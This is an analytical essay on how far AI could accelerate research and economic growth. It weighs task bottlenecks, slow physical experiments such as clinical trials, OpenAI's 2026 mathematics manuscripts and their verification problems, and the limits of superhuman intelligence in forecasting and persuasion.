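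The formula leaves out tasks that no ordinary mind can do. Benjamin Jones assumes, for simplicity, that people can do all research tasks and are equally productive at each of them. Under that assumption, a laboratory could work out a new theory of gravity by hiring enough people, whatever their ability. We can't use his results to judge whether people of ordinary ability could really do such work.

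One way to account for ability is to count such tasks as not yet automated. A more capable AI would then raise the automation share, and the table shows how much that would be worth. If typical ability were enough for 60% of the human tasks and expert ability for 80%, moving from typical to expert ability would be worth as much as an 11-fold fall in the price of the typical AI, approximately. Moving from 80% to 100% would be worth much less, about the same as a 2.4-fold fall in price. Greater ability matters most when AI is close to the point where the tasks left to people make tenfold progress impossible.

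Even this understates the problem when the remaining tasks need exceptional people, because the formula assumes that a laboratory can spend its savings on hiring more people to do them. It can probably hire more technicians, but it can't easily hire more people with Einstein's ability.

### Radford and the first-year students

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a similar model of AI research to avoid a result he finds implausible. Under the usual formula for idea production, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, a larger amount of low-quality work can replace good work within a task, but no amount of it can make up for a task that AI can't do. He admits that treating quality and quantity as interchangeable is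 still questionable within a single task, though less so than for research as a whole.

He asks whether AI research could keep speeding itself up if a company had no more chips or staff than before. That would require AI both to take over more tasks and to do more work on each chip. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 300. If its AI learns more tasks but does no more work on each chip, the laboratory can never get more than 400 researchers' worth of work, because the new tasks have to share the same chips. If the AI instead became far more efficient but learned no new tasks, the laboratory would have to wait for its 100 researchers to finish the tasks AI can't do.

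Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Research speeds up only if this number is above 2, so the margin is tiny. The same doubling cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5. This reduction would raise the limit set by human work about elevenfold, far more than necessary. When he varied the inputs over plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability.

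If he is right, AI research depends more on how quickly the work gets cheaper than on how quickly AI learns to do new kinds of work. But he measures the range of tasks with METR's tests, which consist of software and research tasks with clear goals. His model also omits the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one. Those ratings would be a better measure, but Anthropic has published only the totals.

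### How strong the bottlenecks are

The requirement that AI take over about half of human research tasks depends on θ being −1. Many economists describe bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − θ), so a θ of −1 is a σ of 0.5. Tadepalli reports that growth models usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, and he uses a range from 0 to 0.83. If machines account for a third of research spending, as before, the share of human tasks AI must take over before tenfold progress becomes possible is 85% at a σ of 0, 30% at 0.67, and zero at 0.83. In that last case, sufficiently productive machines could make progress ten times as fast just by doing the tasks they already do.

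The most direct evidence for a θ of −1 comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated θ in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. Among the research teams they compared, a team's success was usually close to the harmonic mean of its members' individual records, so a weak member pulled a team down more than a strong one pulled it up.

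This evidence is relevant to AI, but it is far from what we would need for the model. Knowing that a careless co-author can spoil a paper doesn't tell us what would happen if one step of the research became a thousand times cheaper. Benjamin Jones says the same principles apply whether people or machines vary. They may, but estimates of how well computing power can replace researchers differ widely. According to Tadepalli, they range from a σ of 0, where it cannot replace them at all, to values above 1, where it replaces them easily. Benjamin Jones suggests measuring θ field by field, with experiments that vary the work put into particular tasks.

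He also points out that inverting the large matrix behind a single statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, while his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not advanced nearly that fast, so something else must be holding it back. Computers transformed particle physics too, yet people still do a large share of its important tasks, partly because new tools create new work. AlphaFold's protein predictions have not, by themselves, made drug design as a whole much faster.

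These cases show that enormous gains at a few tasks don't necessarily speed up a whole field. They don't let us estimate θ precisely, because discoveries may have become harder over the same period, which would hide some of the benefit of faster computers. Researchers also used the extra computing power to attempt larger analyses instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

The effect of mistakes on a project is another clue to θ. If failure at one step ruins the whole project, as a leaking seal can destroy a rocket, θ can't be above zero. That seems true of most engineering, but less true of a search for new materials, where one good candidate can make up for thousands of failures.

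### Weak links in the whole economy

Faster research in a few fields would not raise growth tenfold if the rest of the economy stayed as it was. People need more than software and mathematics, and they spend a growing share of their income on whatever remains slow and expensive to produce. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because slow tasks hold back research in each field and slow fields then hold back the economy.

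Suppose software accounts for 2% of an economy's output and θ is −1. If software became free and unlimited, output would rise by only about 2%, or about 4% if everyone who used to write software moved to other work.

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links." They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. They also estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people to machines.

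This supports Benjamin Jones's conclusion that the range of tasks matters more than brilliance at a few of them. But the figure is rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines took over in each year, a step they call "heroic". They also call the March 2026 version of their results preliminary.

They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Even then, most of the acceleration comes only after machines take over the last weak links.

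In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In the working-paper version (2026), he explains that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

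Bayesian Investor, in the personal blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks automation will come sooner than these simulations assume. He therefore expects growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each side takes weak links.

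*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models much faster growth. In its model, better technology in one field helps researchers in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This result holds when bottlenecks are added, as long as machines take over tasks quickly enough.

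We can use the same mathematics to estimate roughly how quickly AI would need to take over tasks. If θ is −1 and machines are plentiful, the most that an economy can produce is proportional to 1 ÷ (share of tasks left to people)². If AI takes over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, that limit rises by 2% a year, which is close to the usual growth rate in rich countries. For the limit to rise by 30% a year, AI would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year.

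AI may be learning software tasks far faster than that. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can handle doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the AI research work that people still do. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, AI would take over about 92% of the remaining work each year. That figure is probably too high for real research, since METR requires only a 50% success rate. But even if each doubling took twenty times as long, or about seven years, AI would take over about 12% of the remaining work each year. That rate across the whole economy would be roughly enough for 30% growth.

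Other sectors may take longer to automate than software. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve at a task by learning from data, including data from related tasks. In that model, automation takes longer to reach the rest of the economy if coding data help little with other work. An AI system can practise programming millions of times, but that may teach it little about fitting a boiler in an old house.

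AI could take over physical work decades later than mental work. Bara gives an example in which an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of thinking. If computing capacity grows by 22% a year, AI can take over all the mental work after about 12 years and all the physical work after about 92. The numbers are only illustrative, and the growth rate is low by recent standards. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year instead, AI could take over the mental work after two and a half years and the physical work after 20.

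## Physical experiments that cannot be sped up

A laboratory that had automated every task would still have to wait for its cells to grow. Nobody is working for much of that time, so more or faster copies of an AI would not shorten the wait.

How much this matters depends on the field. Benjamin Jones expects AI to speed up drug development and particle physics less than mathematics and computer science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same prediction, citing slow and expensive experiments as one reason.

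### Where the time goes

| Kind of waiting | Typical length | What nature fixes | What rules, staff or money can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell cultures and chemical reactions | Days to weeks | How fast cells divide and reactions run | Idle nights and weekends, queues for equipment |
| Animal studies | Months or more | How fast animals grow, age and fall ill | Ethical approval, breeding, whether regulators require the study |
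| Human trials | Years, or decades for long-term effects | How fast a disease develops and a treatment acts | Recruitment, hospital contracts, drug manufacture, official reviews |
| Large instruments | Often more than a decade | How long it takes to collect enough data | Funding, political agreement, design, construction |

Many human cells divide about once a day in a dish, so a scientist who has a thousand and needs a million must wait about ten days. A robot could start the next step at any hour, but it couldn't make the cells divide faster. The standard test of whether a drug causes cancer in rats takes two years, because it covers most of a rat's life. A regulator could waive that test, but nobody could complete it in a month.

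Better planning and cheaper labour could shorten the work of creating a large scientific instrument much more than they could shorten an experiment that lasts a rat's lifetime. The European physics laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the machine produced its first high-energy collisions in March 2010. Most of those 15 years went on raising money, designing, building and repairing. An electrical fault in September 2008 alone delayed the project by more than a year.

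Human trials take longest in medicine, and part of the reason is that most new drugs don't work very well. Amodei points out that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to measure its benefit. Statisticians use a rule of thumb for the size of a trial:

patients in each group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. The trial needs 400 patients in each of two groups if d is 0.2, a small effect, and 25 in each if d is 0.8. Hospitals that together enrolled 20 patients a month would take 40 months to fill the first trial and two and a half months to fill the second.

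An AI that could design much better drugs would shorten their trials, but not the search for rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

### Speed and judgement in a ten-year project

Most research goes in rounds. Scientists plan an experiment, wait for the result, and use it to plan the next one. The time for a whole project is then

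total time = sum over all rounds of (thinking time ÷ speed + waiting time)

where speed is how many times faster than a person the AI thinks.

Suppose a project would take people ten one-year rounds, with 40% of each year spent thinking and 60% spent waiting. The table shows how long the project would take at different thinking speeds, and how long it would take if choosing better experiments halved the number of rounds.

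| Speed of thinking | Ten rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10 times human | 6.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 100 times human | 6.04 years | 3.02 years |
| Unlimited | 6 years | 3 years |

Unlimited thinking speed saves the four years of thinking, which makes the project 1.67 times as fast. Halving the number of experimental rounds saves five years, even at human thinking speed, because each skipped round saves the time its experiment would have taken as well as the thinking. With both changes, the project takes three years.

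Once an AI is ten times as fast as a person, more speed saves little time. Going from 10 to 100 times human speed saves about four months over the whole project, while avoiding a single round saves more than seven.

Whether faster thinking or better judgement shortens a project more depends on how much of the project is spent waiting for experiments. If thinking took up 80% of a ten-year project, unlimited thinking speed would cut it to two years, while halving the number of experimental rounds would cut it only to five. Better judgement saves more time than unlimited speed when the share of rounds it removes is larger than the share of time spent thinking.

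The case for needing above-average ability is strongest when experiments cannot be sped up. A fast AI with the judgement of a typical scientist would choose much the same experiments as that scientist and wait as long for each. An AI with better judgement could tell which experiments were worth running.

Still, the halving is an assumption. An AI of average human ability could also avoid some rounds by being thorough. It could read every relevant paper before starting, notice that someone had already tried the same experiment, and check each plan for a missing control group. That might save a lot of time in a field where many experiments fail through carelessness, but it would save less where careful scientists choose the wrong experiments because nobody understands the biology.

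A year would leave time for only one round of experiments. Even an AI with excellent judgement could therefore finish the project in a year, ten times as fast as people would, only if its first experiment succeeded.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. The outside world, including cells, people and existing software, operates at its own speed. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too complex to predict or untangle. People impose constraints through laws, habits and fears, which he thinks have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, some physical laws are absolute.

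Despite these limits, he expects powerful AI to produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks that by then medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150. He says his list isn't based on any rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are compatible, even though 1,000 years of progress in ten averages 100 a year, because waiting for experiments delays the first results but need not limit how many arrive afterwards. If every important project needs five years of experiments, none will finish in the first year, but thousands could finish in the sixth.

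A long delay harms an economy less than it harms any single project. Suppose a country starts ten times as many drug projects each year, all with the usual chance of success and the usual ten-year delay. After ten years, it will get ten times as many new drugs a year, even though no project has gone faster. Copies of an AI with ordinary ability could help a great deal to run the extra projects, provided there were enough laboratories and patients.

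Amodei's forecast depends on most major discoveries being independent, so that scientists can pursue them at the same time. He thinks many and perhaps most are. But if a century of progress includes a chain of 20 discoveries, each of which depends on the one before it and requires two years of experiments, the chain will take at least 40 years. Nobody knows how long such chains will be in biology.

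Amodei's examples of how AI could ease these limits include tests on cells that replace tests on animals, simpler clinical trials, and new places where trials involve less bureaucracy. These improvements would take time. Before a laboratory can replace mouse tests with cell tests, someone has to show that the cell tests predict what happens in mice or, better, in people. The improvements may come, but they have to come early to matter within the decade he discusses.

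Many biologists are less hopeful. As Amodei describes their view, AI can analyse data better but can't supply more data or improve its quality. He admits that the mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists who moved into biology over the past 30 years did not transform the field as people had hoped. He replies that they brought better analysis, while powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including experiments.

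That is a good answer to the complaint about data, since a biologist who lacks data can collect some, but it is a weaker answer for drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, often because they don't work, though all of them looked promising in cells and animals. Researchers lacked information about the drugs' effects in people, and collecting it takes as long as the trials do.

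### More experiments at once

A laboratory with enough money can replace some rounds of experiments by running more experiments at the same time in each remaining round. Suppose a chemist wants to find the highest temperature at which a reaction works, and there are 64 possible answers. Each test shows whether the answer is above or below the temperature she tried.

| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests |
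|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 63 | 1 | 63 |

An experimenter who runs one test at a time halves the possibilities in each round and needs six rounds. With three tests at a time, she cuts them to a quarter in each round and needs three rounds. If she tests every dividing point at once, she finishes in one round and needs no judgement about where to look, but she runs about ten times as many tests as she would one at a time.

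Testing many possible answers at once would help AI of ordinary ability, but it works only if somebody can list the answers in advance and the tests are easy to run in large numbers. Chemists can run thousands of small reactions side by side, whereas every extra arm of a human trial needs more patients. In the United States, fewer than one in ten adults with cancer join a treatment trial, so running ten times as many trials would need far more volunteers.

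Testing more things also does little good if the test is misleading. In a 2016 study of drug research, Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that raising the correlation between laboratory test results and results in patients by 0.1 could matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. A company with a million routine workers could screen more compounds, but it would gain more from someone who found a better test.

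### Robots in the laboratory

Automated laboratories can run many experiments when each one is small and quick. In 2023, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. The robots had worked quickly, but outside chemists then argued that the lab's software had misread many of the X-ray measurements and that the materials weren't new.

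In a more recent case, a general-purpose AI chose the experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins without living cells, and that Ginkgo's automated laboratory had tested them. The best mixture cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%. People still prepared ingredients, loaded the machines and supervised the work.

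All those mixtures took only six rounds of about 6,000 each, far more per round than a person could test by hand. A fast laboratory can therefore provide a lot of information before the next round has to be planned. But the companies had picked a problem that suits robots, because the reactions take only hours, a machine can measure the result by how brightly the protein glows, and a failed mixture costs little. They also tested only one protein, so the best recipe may not work as well for others.

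Robots would help less with slow experiments. If cells are ready on a Friday evening, a robot could save the 60 hours or so until someone comes in on Monday morning. In a two-year rat study, the same saving would hardly matter.

### Prediction and better measurements

Prediction can replace some experiments. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to choose a biological target for a lung-scarring disease and to design a molecule that acts on it. Going from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months, which is quick for the industry. Testing in people began in 2021, and in June 2025 the company and its collaborators published results from 71 patients who had taken the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose slightly in the group on the highest dose and fell slightly in the placebo group.

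The result was encouraging, but the trial was small and larger ones still had to follow. By then, human testing had lasted more than twice as long as the search for the molecule. If the search had taken one day, patients would have got the drug about a year and a half earlier.

A better measurement can shorten a clinical trial. In the 1990s, researchers learned to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. They could then tell within months whether a drug worked, instead of waiting to see who fell ill or died. Amodei similarly hopes for a reliable measure of how fast a body is ageing, which would save scientists from waiting decades for results.

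Shortcuts that replace a slow outcome with a quicker measurement can fail badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then found that some of those drugs increased deaths. A more able scientist might have been more suspicious, but the trial was still needed to settle the question. Researchers have to check a new measurement against real outcomes at least once, and that first check takes as long as the outcomes take to appear.

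### Faster rules and the COVID-19 vaccines

Regulators have begun to shorten some of the delays they control. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out animal testing for some drugs, beginning with antibody treatments, in favour of computer models and lab-grown human tissue. Two months later, it offered selected companies a decision on a new drug in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. This could save most of a year, but the review starts only after the trials are over, when a typical drug has already been in development for many years.

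The COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly a vaccine can be designed and how much governments can shorten the rest of the process. These are the main dates for the vaccine that Moderna, an American company, developed with government scientists.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the virus's published genome to the vaccine's design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Manufacture and laboratory tests, up to the first injection | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
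| Early human trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Main trial, up to the final results | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Design took two of the 342 days, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have delivered it at most two days earlier if everything else had stayed the same. Design was this quick only because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine copies.

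The length of the main trial depended partly on biology and the epidemic. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the researchers then had to wait for enough of the 30,000 to catch COVID-19 in daily life. The final analysis used 196 cases. If the virus had been rarer that autumn, the trial would have taken longer, however clever its designers were.

Money and organisation explain why the vaccine took months rather than the usual years. Governments paid for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and companies prepared each stage while the previous one was still running. Britain's RECOVERY trial showed the value of organisation in the same year. It tested several existing drugs at once in ordinary hospitals, with simple paperwork. Within about three months, it found that a cheap, decades-old steroid reduced deaths. Doctors already had the drug but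 needed a quick way to learn whether it helped.

Some delay also came from official schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key FDA meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the FDA must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

Amodei says the COVID vaccines won approval in nine months, which fits the time from the first injection to the FDA's decision, and that about two months would arguably have been better. Approval in two months would have required different rules, because the FDA asked for about two months of safety data after the second dose, which came four weeks after the first. The FDA would have had to accept less safety data, and researchers might have had to infect volunteers on purpose. A more intelligent AI could estimate those risks better,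 but people would still have to decide whether to take them.

Amodei thinks developing a drug in one year from start to finish, with a few attempts and many projects in parallel, would be fast enough for his forecast. The vaccines show that one year is possible for a product that works extremely well, against a disease that was spreading quickly, with almost unlimited public money. One year would be much harder to achieve for a drug that slows dementia over ten years.

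### Mathematics has almost no waiting

Mathematicians don't need cells, patients or a particle accelerator, so the waiting term in the time formula is close to zero for them. An AI's speed and the number of copies should therefore matter much more in mathematics than in experimental fields.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model, on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single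 prompt.

At three hours each, the 372 problems would take about 47 days of continuous thinking, and copies of the model working in parallel could finish them in an afternoon. This excludes the computing used on problems the model failed to solve. The published problems are about 9% of those it tried, though International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says OpenAI published only what it judged significant enough.

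A month earlier, the same model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for nearly 90 years. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that this took 88 hours, plus 17 to write the proof in a formal language and verify it. The work used many agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing. No medical experiment has gone from a question to a possible answer of that importance in under a week.

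### How much of the mathematics is right

Many of the manuscripts include a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but many others do not. Problems appeared almost immediately. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company also corrected 14 others, and that a representative said about half of the results had been released without full verification.

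OpenAI said an internal audit found the errors, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the one that led to the withdrawals.

None of the manuscripts had been peer reviewed by 11 October, according to Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026). Xie examined 38 groups of results on prominent problems and found that 19 were labelled as having a Lean proof of the main result, but did not run the proofs. Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of all the main results had a Lean proof.

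A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than a confidently written manuscript, but it can prove the wrong statement. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection. The manuscript is about a two-dimensional object, but the Lean version leaves out the requirement that it be two-dimensional, as OpenAI's notes acknowledge. Somebody still has to decide whether a Lean proof proves what the manuscript claims.

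AI can help judge whether a formal statement matches an ordinary one, though not yet reliably. Qiu and colleagues tested six language models on 197 pairs of statements. The best model was right 83% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 56% of the time.

The Navier–Stokes proof has a similar problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the proof's Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

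*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a real mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own reviewers had missed. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three further reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often OSVerify misses mistakes.

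Mathematicians who have looked at the manuscripts disagree about them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so hard to follow that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

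On 26 October, before anyone could have finished checking the first batch of results, OpenAI claimed solutions to three more long-standing problems. One of the problems concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI is keeping its 1,147-page proof for that problem private while a committee of five physicists checks it.

So mathematics now has delays too. If an expert needed two weeks to check each of the 722 manuscripts, the whole set would take about 30 years of one person's working time. This delay comes from a shortage of people to do the checking, which better software could ease. Software can't shorten the wait in medicine in the same way, because it can't find out today how a patient will be in five years.

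### What the manuscripts say about ordinary ability

The model behind the manuscripts is far above average at mathematics. Most professional mathematicians would be proud to settle one famous open problem, and the model has settled many if even a fraction of these results hold up. The release is good evidence that research can go very fast when it doesn't need physical experiments, but it can't show that copies of a typical mathematician would have got the same results.

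Some signs suggest that thoroughness played a part. Xie found that the manuscripts often apply an established method in a setting where no one seems to have tried it. One manuscript uses a 1983 theorem about functions without approximate fixed points to help with a famous question in group theory. A patient reader of old papers could find some such connections. But Xie also judged several of the methods to be new, though these judgements are provisional because they came from AI readings with limited literature searches.

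Answers that arrive this quickly can still take a long time to affect the economy. One manuscript concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computing in modern AI. The usual method needs about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers, and the best proven limit had been about n^2.37. The manuscript claims that n^2.25 is possible, ignoring smaller factors, but its proof doesn't supply a method. To use the result, an engineer would have to find one, show that it saves time on tables of realistic size, and then perhaps design, manufacture and test a chip to run it.

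## What intelligence beyond the human range would add

The model behind OpenAI's manuscripts can already do mathematics that most professional mathematicians cannot. If an AI had that kind of lead in every subject, how much more it would add to an economy than copies of an ordinary AI would depend on the returns to intelligence above the human level. People have seen those returns only in a few narrow fields, such as chess.

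### Chollet's ball

François Chollet, who designs reasoning tests for AI, thinks intelligence beyond the human range may add little. In posts from March 2026, he calls intelligence a "conversion ratio". Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, explains this as how efficiently a mind turns experience into general understanding. By this definition, a more intelligent mind needs fewer examples to cope with something new.

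A ratio like this has a limit. Someone who has to guess a whole number between 1 and 1,000 by asking yes-or-no questions can always find it in ten by halving the possibilities each time. A bad player might need hundreds of questions, but even the best player can't guarantee finding it in nine. Chollet compares improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which matters less and less once the ball is nearly round. He grants that even clever people fall short of the limit and that machines have faster processing and better memories, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

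The economics writer Noah Smith, who quotes the posts in his newsletter Noahpinion, had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch, a choice that perhaps nobody can make much better than such a person.

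Towell accepts that people learn efficiently from few examples, but argues that notebooks and databases don't make up for their small working memory. A scientist can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but she can think about only around seven at once, so she may miss a pattern that involves all 500. Towell's example is the shape of a protein, which depends on thousands of interactions at the same time. Biologists had supercomputers for decades and still could not predict most protein shapes before AlphaFold.

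AlphaFold can also support Chollet's view, since people built it as a tool. But it shows that learning efficiently from a few cases is only one of the abilities an economy can use. Towell's evidence that people are near the limit was already out of date when he wrote. He said people scored about 85% on Chollet's ARC test and AI systems scored much lower, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, had by then verified a 98% score on the test's first version for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its score doesn't show that it learns more efficiently than people do.

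### Errors that no one can remove

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that chess is a misleading guide to what superior intelligence could do. A machine can calculate far more chess moves than a person, but they think trained people are already close to the "irreducible error" in many other tasks, the mistakes that remain however well anyone reasons.

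Forecasting tournaments offer a way to measure this. Many of them score a forecast by the square of its distance from what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the available evidence supports a probability of p, and a forecaster says q, the average penalty is

p × (1 − p) + (p − q)²

Suppose the evidence gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning, and a forecaster says 60%. Her average penalty is 0.22, of which 0.01 comes from her misjudgment. A perfect reasoner with the same evidence would say 70% and score 0.21, which is less than 5% better. Only better evidence could reduce the remaining 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better polling would do this, so they don't regard the irreducible error as permanent.

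Some questions can't be answered without new evidence, however intelligent the analyst is. A random poll of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and a smarter analyst can't learn from the same answers what the other voters think. Halving the margin takes 4,000 interviews. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, says a smarter reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts".

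Chaos limits prediction even where measurements are plentiful, because small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a 1% error in today's measurements becomes a 64% error in six days. Instruments a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days, and instruments a million times as precise by about 20. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman accepts this limit for the weather. He guesses that an economy a trillion times as large as today's might add about a week to forecasts of which day a storm will arrive.

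These are limits on prediction, and much of an economy can function without it. A builder can put a roof on a house without knowing which week it will rain. Engineers choose materials and designs that behave predictably, and in that kind of work better thinking can keep improving results for longer. The limits matter more to investors, generals and governments, who can't avoid unpredictable events.

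### Two predictions that people can check

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

By the summer of 2026, AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On questions taken from prediction markets, a system from the firm Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on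 newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* strongly objects to that comparison, though Good Judgment works with superforecasters and has a stake in the answer.

On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also took second and fifth place. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false.

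It is too early to say whether forecasting has a ceiling just above the best people. AI scores would reach that level whether they were about to level off or go much higher. Dominus (2026) found one sign of a ceiling. Entrants on ForecastBench see the market price for each market question, and of 527 forecasters tested, human and machine, none reliably beat that price. A price already combines what many traders know, which may leave little for a better reasoner to add. AI still has plenty of room to improve on other kinds of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts think AI is still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

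How AI caught up is more informative than its exact ranking. A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting firm still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, Telling the Future, 2026). Its advantage is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, the firm's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. An ordinary analyst could have done that with a translator and enough time.

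Something similar happened with persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. It was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. But when the AI was limited to human typing speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it, so its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests, so the result doesn't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

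### A model in which intelligence saturates

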